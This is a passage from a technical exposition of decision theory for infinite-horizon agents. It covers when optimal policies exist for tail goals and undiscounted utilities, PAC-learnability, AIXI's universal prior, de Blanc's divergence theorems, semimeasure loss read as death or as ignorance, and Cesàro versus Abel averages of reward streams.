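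The goal for the light is a tail goal, which means that adding or removing a finite beginning never changes whether a history meets it. A tail goal is discontinuous everywhere unless all histories meet it or none do. But *Optimal Strategies in Perfect-Information Stochastic Games with Tail Winning Conditions* (Gimbert and Horn, 2008) proves that both players in such a game have optimal strategies for any tail goal if there are finitely many states and actions. This result covers MDPs, which are the case with only one player. Continuity is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a best policy to exist.

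Their proof turns a nearly optimal policy into an optimal one by restarting it. In the one-player case, the first step is to remove every action that lowers the best achievable probability of success. The agent then follows a nearly optimal policy until its chance of success under that policy falls well below the best achievable from its current state. It then restarts the policy, ignoring the past, which doesn't affect whether a tail goal is met. If the policy is close enough to optimal, the probability of needing another restart is always below some number less than 1, so the agent eventually stops restarting. From then on, its chance of success stays away from zero unless the best achievable chance approaches zero. By a standard result in probability theory, the chance of success given the history so far must approach 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. It therefore approaches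 1 whenever the best achievable chance doesn't approach zero.

Wyeth and Hutter remark that there is often no best policy for bringing about a tail event. This is compatible with Gimbert and Horn's theorem, because Wyeth and Hutter's environments can have infinitely many states. Wyeth and Hutter cite the waiting example in support, but its payoff depends on when the agent first acts, so it isn't a tail goal. The lamp example is a better illustration.

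The long-run average also does not depend on any finite beginning of a history, so it too is discontinuous everywhere. Finite MDPs have a best policy for it, but infinite MDPs may not. Suppose an agent that first acts at step t receives 1 − 1/t at every later step, and nothing while it waits. Its long-run average is then 1 − 1/t, so again acting later is always better and no policy is best. *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2022) notes that infinite MDPs may also lack a best policy when the agent scores a history by the highest or lowest level to which its payoffs keep returning.

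### Agents that weigh all times equally

In an online discussion, Frank_R points out that continuity could be a problem for studying agents with no time discount. Roughly speaking, if an agent has a continuous utility, for any ε only finitely many events can change its utility by more than ε. An agent that cares equally about all times doesn't satisfy this.

Suppose that every reward is 0 or 1, that utility is a continuous function of the reward stream alone, and that swapping the rewards at two steps never changes it. Then all streams have the same utility. A stream with a single 1 has the same utility whether the 1 comes at step 1 or step 1,000,000. As the 1 moves later, the stream converges to all zeros, so by continuity the 1 adds no utility. The same argument shows that the 1s in any stream with finitely many of them can be replaced by 0s, one at a time, without changing its utility.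 Every other stream is a limit of such streams, so by continuity it has the same utility too.

One response is to accept a nearly optimal policy. If utility is bounded, then for every ε > 0 some policy has a value within ε of V\*. In the waiting example, an agent that acts at step 100 gets 0.99. But someone has to choose ε, and the agent has to keep to its plan, because at step 100 it would still gain by waiting longer. Near-optimal policies may also not exist if utility is unbounded. If first acting at step t gave utility t, then for any policy that acts at a fixed step, other policies would be better by arbitrarily large amounts.

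With finitely many actions and percepts, a best policy exists whenever the utility is upper semicontinuous. Suppose an agent loses 1 for every accident, whenever it happens. After n steps, the highest utility still possible is minus the number of accidents so far, which falls to the agent's actual utility as n grows. The utility is therefore upper semicontinuous and a best policy exists, although all policies tie if each has an expected utility of minus infinity. If an agent instead gains 1 for every benefit, its utility is only lower semicontinuous, and it can have the same problem as the agent that always waits. An agent that gives all times equal weight therefore has a best policy if it is minimizing harms, but may not have one if it is maximizing benefits.

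Another option is to keep the undiscounted sum and restrict the environments. Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 proof covers this case by assuming that each policy's expected remaining reward tends to zero. This assumption is too weak as stated. The waiting environment satisfies it, because every policy either collects its one reward at a fixed step or never collects it, but no policy is best in that environment. The proof needs the stronger condition described earlier, that the most any policy can still collect tends to zero.

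Frank_R accepts the restriction because undiscounted rewards may have no finite sum anyway and learning theory usually assumes discounting or a finite horizon. This justifies the restriction only as a convenience, and gives an agent that cares equally about all times no reason to change its preferences. Research on learning provides a stronger argument for the restriction.

### Learning from finite data

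An agent that doesn't know its environment has to learn about it from a finite number of observations. An objective is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some algorithm can find a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, using a number of samples that depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. Yang and colleagues prove that every continuous objective is PAC-learnable in finite MDPs.

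The algorithm cuts each history off after H steps, where H is large enough that later steps can change the utility only slightly. It picks an arbitrary continuation of each history of length H and gives that continuation's utility as a single reward at step H. With the history so far as the state, this is an ordinary finite-horizon problem, for which learning algorithms with guarantees already exist. If the utility is computable, a program can also find H. The theorem guarantees that a finite number of samples is enough, but the number may be impractical, since ten states and two actions already allow about ten trillion histories of length ten.

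Discontinuous objectives can be impossible to PAC-learn, even if a best policy exists. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) study goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". They prove that such a goal is PAC-learnable if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a history meets it. For a utility that is always 0 or 1, this condition is equivalent to continuity, because two utilities less than 1 apart must be equal.

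Suppose an agent wants to reach a goal state eventually. At each step, one of its two actions leads to the goal with probability p, and the other leads to a permanent trap with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. The agent doesn't know which action is which. Always choosing the right action reaches the goal with probability 1, while always choosing the wrong one never does. But if p is one in a million, an agent that takes 10,000 samples has only about a 1% chance of seeing a transition to the goal or the trap, and otherwise it has to guess. However many samples an algorithm takes, p can be small enough that it will probably have to guess.

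A discounting agent doesn't need to know which action is right, because a wrong guess barely lowers its utility. If it has a discount factor of 0.95 and receives 1 on reaching the goal, the right action adds only about 0.00002. Yang and colleagues note that long-run average reward has the same difficulty as the temporal-logic goals, and that guarantees for it require further assumptions about the environment.

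Outside temporal logic, continuity isn't necessary for learning. Yang and colleagues give the example of a utility that is 0 for the single sequence abaabaaab…, in which the runs of a grow longer, and 1 for every other sequence. This utility is discontinuous, but a memoryless policy in a finite MDP has zero probability of producing that sequence, so an algorithm can recommend any such policy without taking samples. They know of no objective like this one in the literature, and they conjecture that their condition covers most, if not all, learnable objectives that researchers have proposed.

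## Expected utility under a prior over all computable environments

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, starts with a prior that gives positive probability to every computable environment. A prior this broad causes two problems for expected utility. If the utility has no upper limit, its expectation is usually infinite or undefined. Some of the agent's hypotheses also stop making predictions, so its predicted probabilities add up to less than 1.

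### AIXI and the universal prior

Each of AIXI's hypotheses assigns probabilities to the next percept, based on the history and the latest action. The universal prior gives a hypothesis ν the weight w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Each extra bit therefore halves the weight. The weights add up to at most 1 because no valid program is the beginning of another.

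AIXI predicts percepts by averaging over all its hypotheses:

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ w(ν) × ν(percepts | actions)

After each percept, AIXI multiplies the weight of every hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that percept, and rescales the weights. It follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward under the mixture ξ. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of machine intelligence, which scores any agent by its expected reward over all computable environments, weighted in the same way. By definition, AIXI has the highest possible score.

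In the standard form of AIXI, every policy has a finite value. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the discount weights are summable, and that there are finitely many actions and percepts. The discounted sum is then continuous, so a best policy exists. Without discounting, every policy has an infinite expected total reward, because one of the computable environments gives a reward of 1 at every step whatever the agent does, and even a tiny probability of an infinite total makes the expectation infinite.

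### Gambles with no finite expectation

A gamble can have an infinite expectation even if every prize is finite. In the St. Petersburg game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces to Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1713, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ if that happens on toss n. Each possible n has probability 1/2ⁿ and so adds 1 to the expectation, making the total 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞. Yet the player has a 75% chance of winning no more than 4.

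Gabriel Cramér suggested in 1728 that the usefulness of money grows more slowly than the amount. If utility is the square root of the prize, the St. Petersburg game has an expected utility of about 2.41, the same as a guaranteed payment of 5.83. But if the prize for toss n is raised to 4ⁿ, its square root is 2ⁿ, and the expected utility is infinite again. Large enough prizes make expected utility infinite for any utility function with no upper limit, as long as the game can offer prizes of arbitrarily high utility.

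Cramér also suggested capping the value of the prizes. If no prize counts for more than 2²⁴, about 17 million, the original game is worth only 25, because the first 24 outcomes contribute 1 each and all the later ones together contribute 1 more. Doubling the cap adds 1 to the game's value.

Hájek and Smithson argue, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the uncapped game has infinite expected utility for any agent that gives the offer a positive probability of being genuine. Their argument is a reply to the objection that the game is unrealistic because no bank could pay the larger prizes. AIXI can't give the offer probability zero, because its prior gives positive weight to every computable hypothesis.

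The Pasadena game described earlier has no expectation, not even an infinite one, because the sum depends on the order in which the outcomes are added. Meacham, in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, concludes that expected utility can't be used to decide whether to play. It can't even explain why adding 1 to every payoff would make the game better.

Kenny Easwaran proposed valuing the Pasadena game at about 0.693, because the average payoff over a large, fixed number of plays is very likely to be close to that. This is reasonable for a gambler who plays many times, but an agent that acts forever in one unknown environment faces its uncertainty about that environment only once, so it has no such average to rely on.

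### De Blanc's theorems

Under a universal prior, ordinary decisions become gambles of this kind when utility is unbounded. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (De Blanc, 2007) considers an agent that sends a whole number k to its environment and gets a whole number back. De Blanc makes three assumptions.

- The hypotheses include every computable function from whole numbers to whole numbers that agrees with the finitely many outputs the agent has already seen.
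- Each of these functions has positive probability. Given any program for the function, there is a computable way to find a positive lower bound on that probability.
- The absolute value of the agent's utility is always at least as large as some unbounded computable function of the output.

The universal prior satisfies the second assumption. If a program for a hypothesis has L bits, the shortest one has at most L bits, so the hypothesis has weight at least 2⁻ᴸ.

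De Blanc proves that the expected utility of any input the agent hasn't already tried is then an infinite sum that doesn't converge, because short programs can produce enormous numbers. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, an informal note, describes an agent that gains the same utility from every long, happy life. One family of programs reproduces everything the agent has observed and then simulates f(m) such lives. Specifying m takes at most about 2 log₂ m bits, so the programs' weights shrink no faster than 1/m². The note uses an extremely fast-growing f, but f(m) = 2ᵐ is enough to prevent convergence. The contributions to expected utility are then at least proportional to 2ᵐ/m², which is about 10 for m = 10, 2,600 for m = 20 and 1.2 million for m = 30.

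De Blanc's theorem also has to cover priors with much smaller weights and utilities that grow very slowly. His proof has four steps.

1. Number all programs, and let B(n) be the largest output that any program up to number n gives for the input k, ignoring programs that never finish. B is larger than any given computable function f infinitely often. Otherwise, adding a constant to f would give a computable function that is always larger than B. But a program can refer to its own number, so some program outputs the value of this function at its own number, which is more than B allows.
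2. Turn each program into a hypothesis that agrees with the data so far. For any other input, the hypothesis runs the original program on k to get a number N, and then outputs a number whose utility has an absolute value of at least N.
3. Since the prior has computable lower bounds, some computable function q(n) is at least as large as 1/probability for every hypothesis built from a program up to number n. B exceeds q infinitely often, so infinitely many hypotheses have a utility at least as large, in absolute value, as 1 divided by their probability.
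4. Each of these hypotheses contributes at least 1 to the sum in absolute value. The terms therefore don't approach zero, and the sum can't converge.

The same argument is shorter if we use a program that reads its own source code. The program computes a lower bound on its own probability, say one in a billion, and then outputs a number whose utility is at least a billion in absolute value. There are infinitely many such programs, and each contributes at least 1 in absolute value to the expected utility sum.

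More data can't solve the problem. Whatever the agent has observed, for every computable continuation there is a program that reproduces those observations exactly and then follows that continuation. Since such a program assigns probability 1 to the observed data, updating never lowers its weight.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that acts forever and whose utility depends on its infinite sequence of percepts. He calls a utility computably unbounded from above if a program can find, for any number, a finite percept sequence that guarantees a utility above that number. Every policy's expected utility is then either +∞ or undefined. If the utility is computably unbounded from below, the expectation is either −∞ or undefined, and if the utility is computably unbounded in both directions, the expectation is undefined.

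Adding up the differences between two policies' utilities in each environment also gives an undefined sum if the policies start with different actions. Subtraction cancels the environments in this proof, because they produce the same percepts whatever the agent does and so affect all policies equally. But some other environments give an enormous utility only to agents whose first action is a, and others only to agents whose first action is b. By the same argument, each kind contributes infinitely many terms of at least 1 in absolute value, and the two kinds have opposite signs.

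### When percepts are finite

A continuous utility is bounded if there are finitely many actions and percepts. De Blanc calls a utility computable if a program can compute upper and lower bounds on it that converge to its true value as more percepts arrive. Any such utility is continuous, so it is bounded when there are finitely many percepts. The 2009 theorem doesn't apply in that case, which makes it more limited than its wording suggests.

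De Blanc requires only that each percept be a whole number, so there are infinitely many possible percepts. For example, a utility equal to the first percept is both computable and unbounded.

With finitely many percepts, the theorem applies only to discontinuous utilities. Suppose each percept is 0 or 1, and the utility is the number of 1s before the first 0, or zero if no 0 ever comes. Seeing n 1s and then a 0 guarantees a utility of n, so the utility is computably unbounded from above. It is discontinuous at the endless sequence of 1s, which has utility 0, because sequences that match it for a long time before their first 0 have large utilities. For each m, consider an environment that gives the agent 2ᵐ 1s and then a 0, for a utility of 2ᵐ. The weights of these environments again shrink no faster than 1/m², so the expected utility is infinite.

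Most models of AIXI have finitely many percepts, so requiring the utility function to be continuous solves de Blanc's problem and also guarantees that a best policy exists. Continuity isn't enough for an agent whose percepts can be arbitrarily large numbers.

### Ways around the theorems

One attempted counterexample to the 2007 theorem assigns probabilities 3/4, 3/16, 3/64, … to hypotheses 1, 2, 3, …. Hypothesis i never outputs more than 2ⁱ, and the utility equals the output. The expected utility is then at most 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + … = 3, even though the utility is unbounded.

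The calculation is correct, but the example violates the first assumption. The agent has seen only finitely many outputs, so it must give positive probability to every computable function that agrees with them. For each hypothesis on the list, infinitely many other functions match it on the inputs tried so far but give completely different outputs on others. Including all of them makes the sum diverge again.

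The example shows that a narrower set of hypotheses can work, which is one of the remedies de Blanc suggests. But leaving the others out is hard to justify, because the agent would have to give probability zero to some hypotheses that fit all its evidence, and no later evidence could make it reconsider.

A less drastic remedy keeps every hypothesis but makes those with large utilities less probable. If the weight w of a hypothesis with utility N (at least 1) is divided by N, the hypothesis contributes only w, so the sum converges for a single decision. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* mentions one such idea, a "leverage penalty". One rationale is that in a universe of N agents, a given agent is unlikely to be the one whose choice decides the fate of all the others. But the note objects that this rationale wouldn't apply to beings that matter morally but aren't agents, and a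 program could simulate many of them.

De Blanc's theorem does not apply to the adjusted prior, which violates the second assumption. Finding the penalty for a program requires running it to see what utility results, and the program may never finish. The adjusted weights therefore have no computable positive lower bound. Some see this as a reason not to draw strong conclusions from the theorem. But a penalty based on utility also has the strange consequence that two agents with the same evidence and different goals would disagree about which environment they are probably in.

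An uncomputable utility can also fall outside the theorem. De Blanc gives the example of a utility equal to the Kolmogorov complexity of the percept sequence, which he says is unbounded but has a finite expectation. The expectation is finite under a sample prior he describes, which gives program number i a probability proportional to 2⁻ⁱ, but infinite under AIXI's prior. About 2ʲ whole numbers have j binary digits. When each is written as a percept sequence, most have a complexity of about j or more, and each has a weight of at least about 1/(2ʲj²) under AIXI's prior. Together they contribute at least about 1/j to the expectation, and the sum over j, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, is infinite.

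De Blanc regards the assumption that utility depends only on percepts as perhaps his most questionable. He compares it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the families themselves. His theorem doesn't cover an agent that cares about the world directly, but the example of the simulated lives does. That agent may never perceive the lives it cares about, but its expected utility is still infinite.

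De Blanc suggests that the simplest remedy may be to bound the utility. If utility never exceeds M in absolute value, a hypothesis with probability one in a billion can contribute at most a billionth of M to expected utility. The expected-utility axioms even require a bound if they apply to gambles with infinitely many outcomes. If utility were unbounded, an agent could be offered a gamble that gives it some chance of playing a St. Petersburg game whose prizes are utilities, and otherwise a prize worth 1. Any nonzero chance of playing makes the gamble better than a certain prize worth 2, because this would hold even if the game stopped after some large number of tosses. With no chance of playing, the gamble is worth only 1. No probability of playing therefore makes the gamble exactly as good as the prize worth 2, which violates the continuity axiom.

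That argument for a bound isn't decisive, because someone who faces such a gamble may have reason to reject the axiom instead, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Someone also has to choose the bound, which limits how much the agent can care about very large outcomes. An agent that cares about the number of lives saved would, once that number is large enough, have to treat doubling it as almost no improvement.

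Another old proposal is to ignore very small probabilities. In 1777, Buffon suggested ignoring any below 1 in 10,000. But each order of a shuffled deck has a much smaller probability than that, and one of them is certain to occur. An agent with a universal prior has the same difficulty, since any sufficiently detailed hypothesis about its environment has a tiny weight.

### Hypotheses that stop predicting

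Bounding the utility doesn't solve the problem of missing probability. A program may give probabilities for the first few percepts and then run forever without producing any more. Suppose it gives probability 1 to a history x but only 0.6 in total to all the ways x could continue. The missing 0.4 is the semimeasure loss at x. A semimeasure ν is an assignment that allows such losses:

ν(x) ≥ the sum of ν(xa) over all possible next symbols a

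In an ordinary probability distribution, the two sides are always equal.

AIXI can't leave these hypotheses out because, as Wyeth and Hutter explain, no algorithm can determine which programs keep predicting forever. The mixture ξ therefore includes them and has missing probability too. In a simplified case with two equally likely hypotheses, one predicts endless 1s and the other predicts a single 1 and then nothing. The mixture gives probability 1 to the first 1 but only 1/2 to a second one.

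If the probabilities sum to less than one, even the value of a policy is ambiguous. Leike and Hutter compare two formulas for this value that agree for ordinary probability distributions. In their example, action α gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, while action β gives a small reward, say 0.01, and then zeros forever.

Hutter originally used the iterative formula for AIXI with an infinite horizon. It adds up the rewards in histories that last m steps and then lets m grow, so rewards count only in histories that continue forever. This makes α worth 0 and β worth 0.01 (with a first discount weight of 1 and no rescaling). The recursive formula weights each reward by the probability of receiving it, so α is worth 1. Only this formula gives the expected reward, and Leike and Hutter recommend it, partly because it is also easier to approximate.

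### Missing probability as death

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. If no percept comes, the agent never acts again, because its policy needs a percept to respond to. The paper proves that, under the recursive formula, every policy has the same value as in a modified environment where the missing probability leads to a permanent state with a reward of 0.

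Death therefore has a value of 0, though nobody chose that number. It is the worst possible outcome if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best if they lie between −1 and 0. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death when rewards are nonnegative and it can still get positive reward by surviving. When all rewards are negative, the agent takes an action that leads to certain death if one is available. Subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change the optimal policy in ordinary discounted problems, but here it can make a self-preserving agent suicidal.

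An agent that has to learn its environment will also become more confident that it is safe from dying the longer it survives. Suppose AIXI compares a risky environment, in which it has a 1/2 chance of dying at every step, with a version that has the same percepts and no risk. Each step it survives halves the odds in favour of the risky environment. If it starts out thinking the risky environment is nine times as likely as the safe one, after surviving ten steps it considers the safe one more than 100 times as likely.

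The updating is correct, since few agents survive ten steps in the risky environment, and those that die can't revise their beliefs. But a surviving agent's estimate of its risk can be far too low. Martin and colleagues prove that, along the history AIXI actually experiences, the probability it assigns to dying at the next step tends to zero even in risky environments.

The agent may still believe that other actions would kill it. If it has always avoided jumping off a cliff, its survival is no evidence about what would happen if it jumped.

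### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program that stops producing output hasn't necessarily predicted that the world will end. They suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. A semimeasure then stands for the set of probability distributions that give every event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. Each distribution assigns the missing probability to possible continuations in a different way.

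To get a single value for a policy, they use the Choquet integral. For a utility u that is never negative, it is

∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 to infinity

For an ordinary probability distribution, this is the usual expectation. For the semimeasures here, if utility is bounded, it equals the lowest expected utility across the distributions in the set. This means assuming the worst possible continuation wherever a hypothesis stops.

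If 0 is among the possible rewards and none are negative, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever. The Choquet integral of the discounted sum then equals its expected value on the death reading. Otherwise, the two can rank policies differently.

In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, for example, the agent chooses action 1 or 2 at each step and receives a reward equal to the action's number. Each time it chooses 2, the environment has a 1/2 chance of ending before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

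Always choosing 1 is safe and worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always chooses 2 receives its t-th reward with probability 2⁻ᵗ. On the death reading, this policy is worth

2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2/3

so the safe policy is better.

On the ignorance reading, the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so in the worst case the agent receives 1 at every step after the hypothesis stops. The expected reward at step t is then 2 × 2⁻ᵗ + 1 × (1 − 2⁻ᵗ) = 1 + 2⁻ᵗ. Weighting these rewards by 2⁻ᵗ and adding them up gives 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, so the risky policy is better.

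This reversal depends on whether a reward of 0 is possible, not on pessimism. If the missing rewards were all 2 instead of 1, the risky policy would be worth 2, so it beats the safe policy however one fills in the missing probability. But adding 0 to the list of possible rewards lowers the Choquet value from 4/3 to 2/3, even if no reward in this environment is ever 0.

One clear advantage of the ignorance reading is that subtracting the same number from every reward lowers all Choquet values equally, because the worst continuation gets worse by the same amount. The table shows the effect of subtracting 2 from every reward in the perilous environment.

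| Possible rewards | Safe policy, both readings | Risky policy, death | Risky policy, ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| −1 and 0 | −1 | 0 | −2/3 |

On the death reading, the subtraction reverses the ranking. On the ignorance reading, the risky policy is better by 1/3 in both rows.

If a designer believes that the environment can end, the death reading is right, but the designer should explicitly choose the utility of ending instead of leaving it at 0. A general utility function requires this choice, because the agent needs a utility for every finite history at which its life might stop. If the missing probability is only a limitation of the agent's hypotheses, the ignorance reading is more natural, though Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

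Wyeth and Hutter also discuss a method from Ray Solomonoff, who introduced the universal prior. At each step, the method scales up the predicted probabilities until they add up to 1. In the perilous environment, this removes the risk entirely and makes the risky policy worth 2. But they see no canonical way to redistribute the missing probability.

### What a program can compute

A well-defined value may still be impossible to calculate. Leike and Hutter prove that no computable policy is optimal for AIXI's mixture. If one were, an environment could run that policy to predict the agent's every action. It could then give a reward of 0 as long as the agent follows the policy, and 1 forever after the agent first deviates. This environment is computable, so it has some positive prior weight w.

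If the agent follows its policy in this environment, it learns to predict the zeros, and its expected value from continuing eventually falls below w. But deviating has expected value at least w, because the environment still has at least its prior weight and would give reward 1 at every later step. The policy therefore isn't optimal.

Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should meet the weaker standard of limit computability, since otherwise an ordinary computer can't even approximate the ideal. A quantity is limit computable if a program can produce a series of guesses that converge to the correct value, even if there is no way to tell how close the current guess is.

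With the recursive formula and nonnegative rewards, the best achievable value is limit computable, and so is some policy that always comes within a chosen ε of it. With the iterative formula, this fails for some versions of the universal prior, because the value depends on which histories continue forever. Finding an exactly optimal policy can be harder than finding a nearly optimal one, because when two actions seem equally good, the agent may never find out whether one is slightly better.

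An ordinary program can find a nearly optimal policy if the agent knows its environment, the environment's probabilities sum to one, and the discount weights are computable. The program only needs to plan until the remaining discount weight is negligible. Limiting AIXI to a finite horizon does not, in general, make even a nearly optimal policy computable, because AIXI's prior is uncomputable.

A further advantage of the Choquet integral, proved by Wyeth and Hutter, is that a program can compute its value from below if the utility is nonnegative, continuous and itself computable from below. This means that the program's estimates only rise towards the true value. As the program runs, it finds more probability for particular continuations. None of these can be worse than the worst case it had assumed, so the estimate never falls.

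If missing probability is interpreted as death, with utility 0, and rewards can be negative, the utility estimates can fall. The program counts the missing probability as death until it finds a continuation, which may have negative utility. Even estimates that only rise don't immediately make AIXI easier to approximate. Leike and Hutter's result needs only limit computability, and updating on new percepts often destroys the guarantee that estimates only rise, because it divides one rising estimate by another.

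## Long-run averages and discounting that tends to zero

An agent can also score a reward stream by its long-run average. If the rewards are bounded, so is the average, and every step counts equally, which isn't possible with summable weights. Let Aₘ be the mean of the first m rewards:

Aₘ = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) / m

The average reward is the limit of Aₘ as m grows, if this limit exists. When rewards are random, rₜ is the expected reward at step t. For Sam, always partying has an average of 4 and always relaxing has an average of about 6.36. Relaxing is therefore better, and this comparison doesn't require a discount factor.

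### When the average exists

The average may not exist even if every reward is 0 or 1. Suppose the stream consists of runs that double in length: one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on. At the end of each run of 0s, exactly a third of the rewards so far are 1s. At the ends of successive runs of 1s, the share is 1, then 5/7, then 21/31, and it approaches 2/3. Aₘ therefore keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3 and has no limit.

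For such streams, one can use the lower limit of Aₘ, here 1/3, or the upper limit, here 2/3. Both exist for all bounded rewards, but ranking policies by either limit can violate the independence axiom of expected utility. For example, swapping the 0s and 1s gives another stream with a lower limit of 1/3. A fair coin toss between the two streams has an expected reward of 1/2 at every step, so its average is 1/2. An agent that ranks policies by the lower limit of their average expected reward would therefore prefer the coin toss to either stream, although it considers the two streams equally good.

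A stationary policy in a finite MDP always has a long-run average reward. Jonsson (2020) explains in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* that the policy's expected rewards are the sum of a periodic sequence and a sequence with a finite total. For example, if Sam starts healthy and always parties, the expected reward at step t is 4 + 6 × 0.6ᵗ⁻¹. The second term sums to 15 over all steps, so it adds at most 15/m to the average over the first m steps. This shrinks to zero as m grows, so the long-run average is 4.

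*Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits* (Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang, 2013) shows how easily the average can fail to exist otherwise. In an MDP with one state and two actions, with rewards 0 and 1, a policy that depends on time can produce any stream of 0s and 1s, including the doubling runs. With infinitely many states, even a stationary policy can have no average, because the agent may enter a new state at every step and collect the next reward of any given stream. With finitely many states, however, the best achievable score is the same whether it is defined with lower or upper limits.

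A small change in the policy can make the long-run average jump, as *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) points out. For an agent that gets a reward of 1 per step until it leaves and 0 afterwards, the average is 1 if it never leaves, but 0 if it leaves with any positive probability per step. Undiscounted totals have the same problem.

### Longer lives, greater patience and older agents

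Three limits can seem to describe an agent that cares about the distant future. The table applies them to the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, …, with geometric weights in the last two rows.

| What changes | Quantity | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The lifetime m grows | Mean of the first m rewards | Tends to 1/2 |
| The discount factor g tends to 1 | (1 − g) times the discounted sum from step 1 | Equals 1/(1 + g), so tends to 1/2 |
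| The agent's age k grows while g stays fixed | Weighted mean Vₖ of the rewards from step k onwards | Alternates between 1/(1 + g) and g/(1 + g) |

With g = 0.95, the agent in the last row values its future at 0.513 before each 1 and 0.487 before each 0. The gap between these two values never shrinks, because the agent's effective horizon does not grow with age.

Mathematicians call the mean in the first row a Cesàro mean and the one in the second row an Abel mean. Hardy and Littlewood proved that for any bounded stream, if either mean has a limit, so does the other, and the two limits are equal. Theorems of this kind are called Tauberian. One direction follows from rewriting the discounted sum in terms of averages:

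(1 − g)(r₁ + g r₂ + g² r₃ + …) = (1 − g)² (A₁ + 2g A₂ + 3g² A₃ + …)

The weights on the right add up to 1. As g approaches 1, the weight on any particular Aₙ shrinks to zero, so the late averages dominate. If Aₙ approaches some number as n grows, the discounted mean approaches the same number as g approaches 1.

Proving the converse, that the averages converge whenever the discounted mean does, is harder, and the converse can fail if rewards are unbounded. For the stream 1, −2, 3, −4, …, the discounted mean is (1 − g)/(1 + g)², which tends to 0 as g tends to 1, but the averages end up alternating between about 1/2 and −1/2.

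The average of the doubling runs has no limit, so by the same theorem their discounted mean has no limit as g tends to 1. But discounting smooths the swings, so the discounted mean moves only between about 0.497 and 0.503, while the average moves between 1/3 and 2/3.

The theorem concerns one fixed stream. If an agent chooses a new policy for each lifetime or discount factor, the stream changes each time, and the agent's best average and best discounted scores can have different limits. *Lack of Equality between Abel and Cesàro Limits in Discrete Optimal Control* (Shvartsman, 2020) constructs such a case. In a simplified version, the agent picks a whole number n, then receives 0 for n steps, 1 for the next n steps, and 0 forever after.

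- If the agent lives for m steps, its best choice is n = m/2, which gives an average of 1/2.
- If it discounts, its score is gⁿ − g²ⁿ. This is never more than 1/4, which it reaches when gⁿ = 1/2.
- If it lives forever and doesn't discount, every n gives an average of 0.

The best scores therefore stay near 1/2 and 1/4, however long the agent's life or however close g is to 1. *On an example for the Uniform Tauberian theorem in abstract control systems* (Khlopin, 2016) gives a condition that rules out such gaps. Suppose the agent can join the beginning of one possible course of events to the continuation of another. The two limits then agree if either kind of best score converges uniformly, meaning at a rate that doesn't depend on the starting state. In finite MDPs, the two limits always agree.

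### How an ageing agent values its future

Hutter compares the long-run average reward with Vₖ, the value that an agent with fixed discount weights assigns to its future at step k, as k grows. He assumes that rewards are bounded and that the weights have a finite sum and never increase. Under these assumptions, the average equals the limit of Vₖ for every reward stream where both exist.

Whether one of them guarantees the other depends on how fast the agent's horizon grows. In his theorems, Hutter measures the horizon as Gₖ/gₖ, the remaining weight divided by the current weight.

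| Discount | Gₖ/gₖ | Does Vₖ converge if the average exists? | Does the average exist if Vₖ converges? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 1/(1 − g) | Not always | Yes |
| Quadratic | k + 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Power | about k/ε | Yes | Yes |
| Near-harmonic | about k ln k | Yes | Not always |

An average can converge only if each run of unusually high or low rewards is short compared with the time before it. A horizon proportional to the agent's age then covers more and more runs, so their effects cancel. For example, the stream of one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on has an average of 1/2, and Vₖ with quadratic weights also tends to 1/2. With geometric weights, a long enough run fills the whole horizon, so Vₖ is close to 1 at the start of a long run of 1s and close to 0 at the start of a long run of 0s.

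Hutter proves that if every average from step k − 1 onwards is within ε of a number α, then Vₖ is within (1 + 2kgₖ/Gₖ)ε of α. With quadratic weights, kgₖ/Gₖ is less than 1, so the error is at most 3ε. With geometric weights, kgₖ/Gₖ equals (1 − g)k, so the error bound grows without limit as k increases.

The converse can fail when the horizon grows too fast, as the doubling runs show. With near-harmonic weights, the horizon eventually covers any given number of runs, so Vₖ tends to 1/2 even though the average does not converge. With quadratic weights, Vₖ instead oscillates between 1/3 and 2/3, as the average does.

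The requirement that weights never increase is necessary. If all odd steps have weight 0, the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … has value 0 at every age, but its average is 1/2.

These results strengthen the case for quadratic weights, since an agent that uses them comes to value its future at the long-run average without anyone having to raise a discount factor. However, the results concern the reward stream the agent actually receives, so they don't rule out the permanent mistakes that early impatience can cause.

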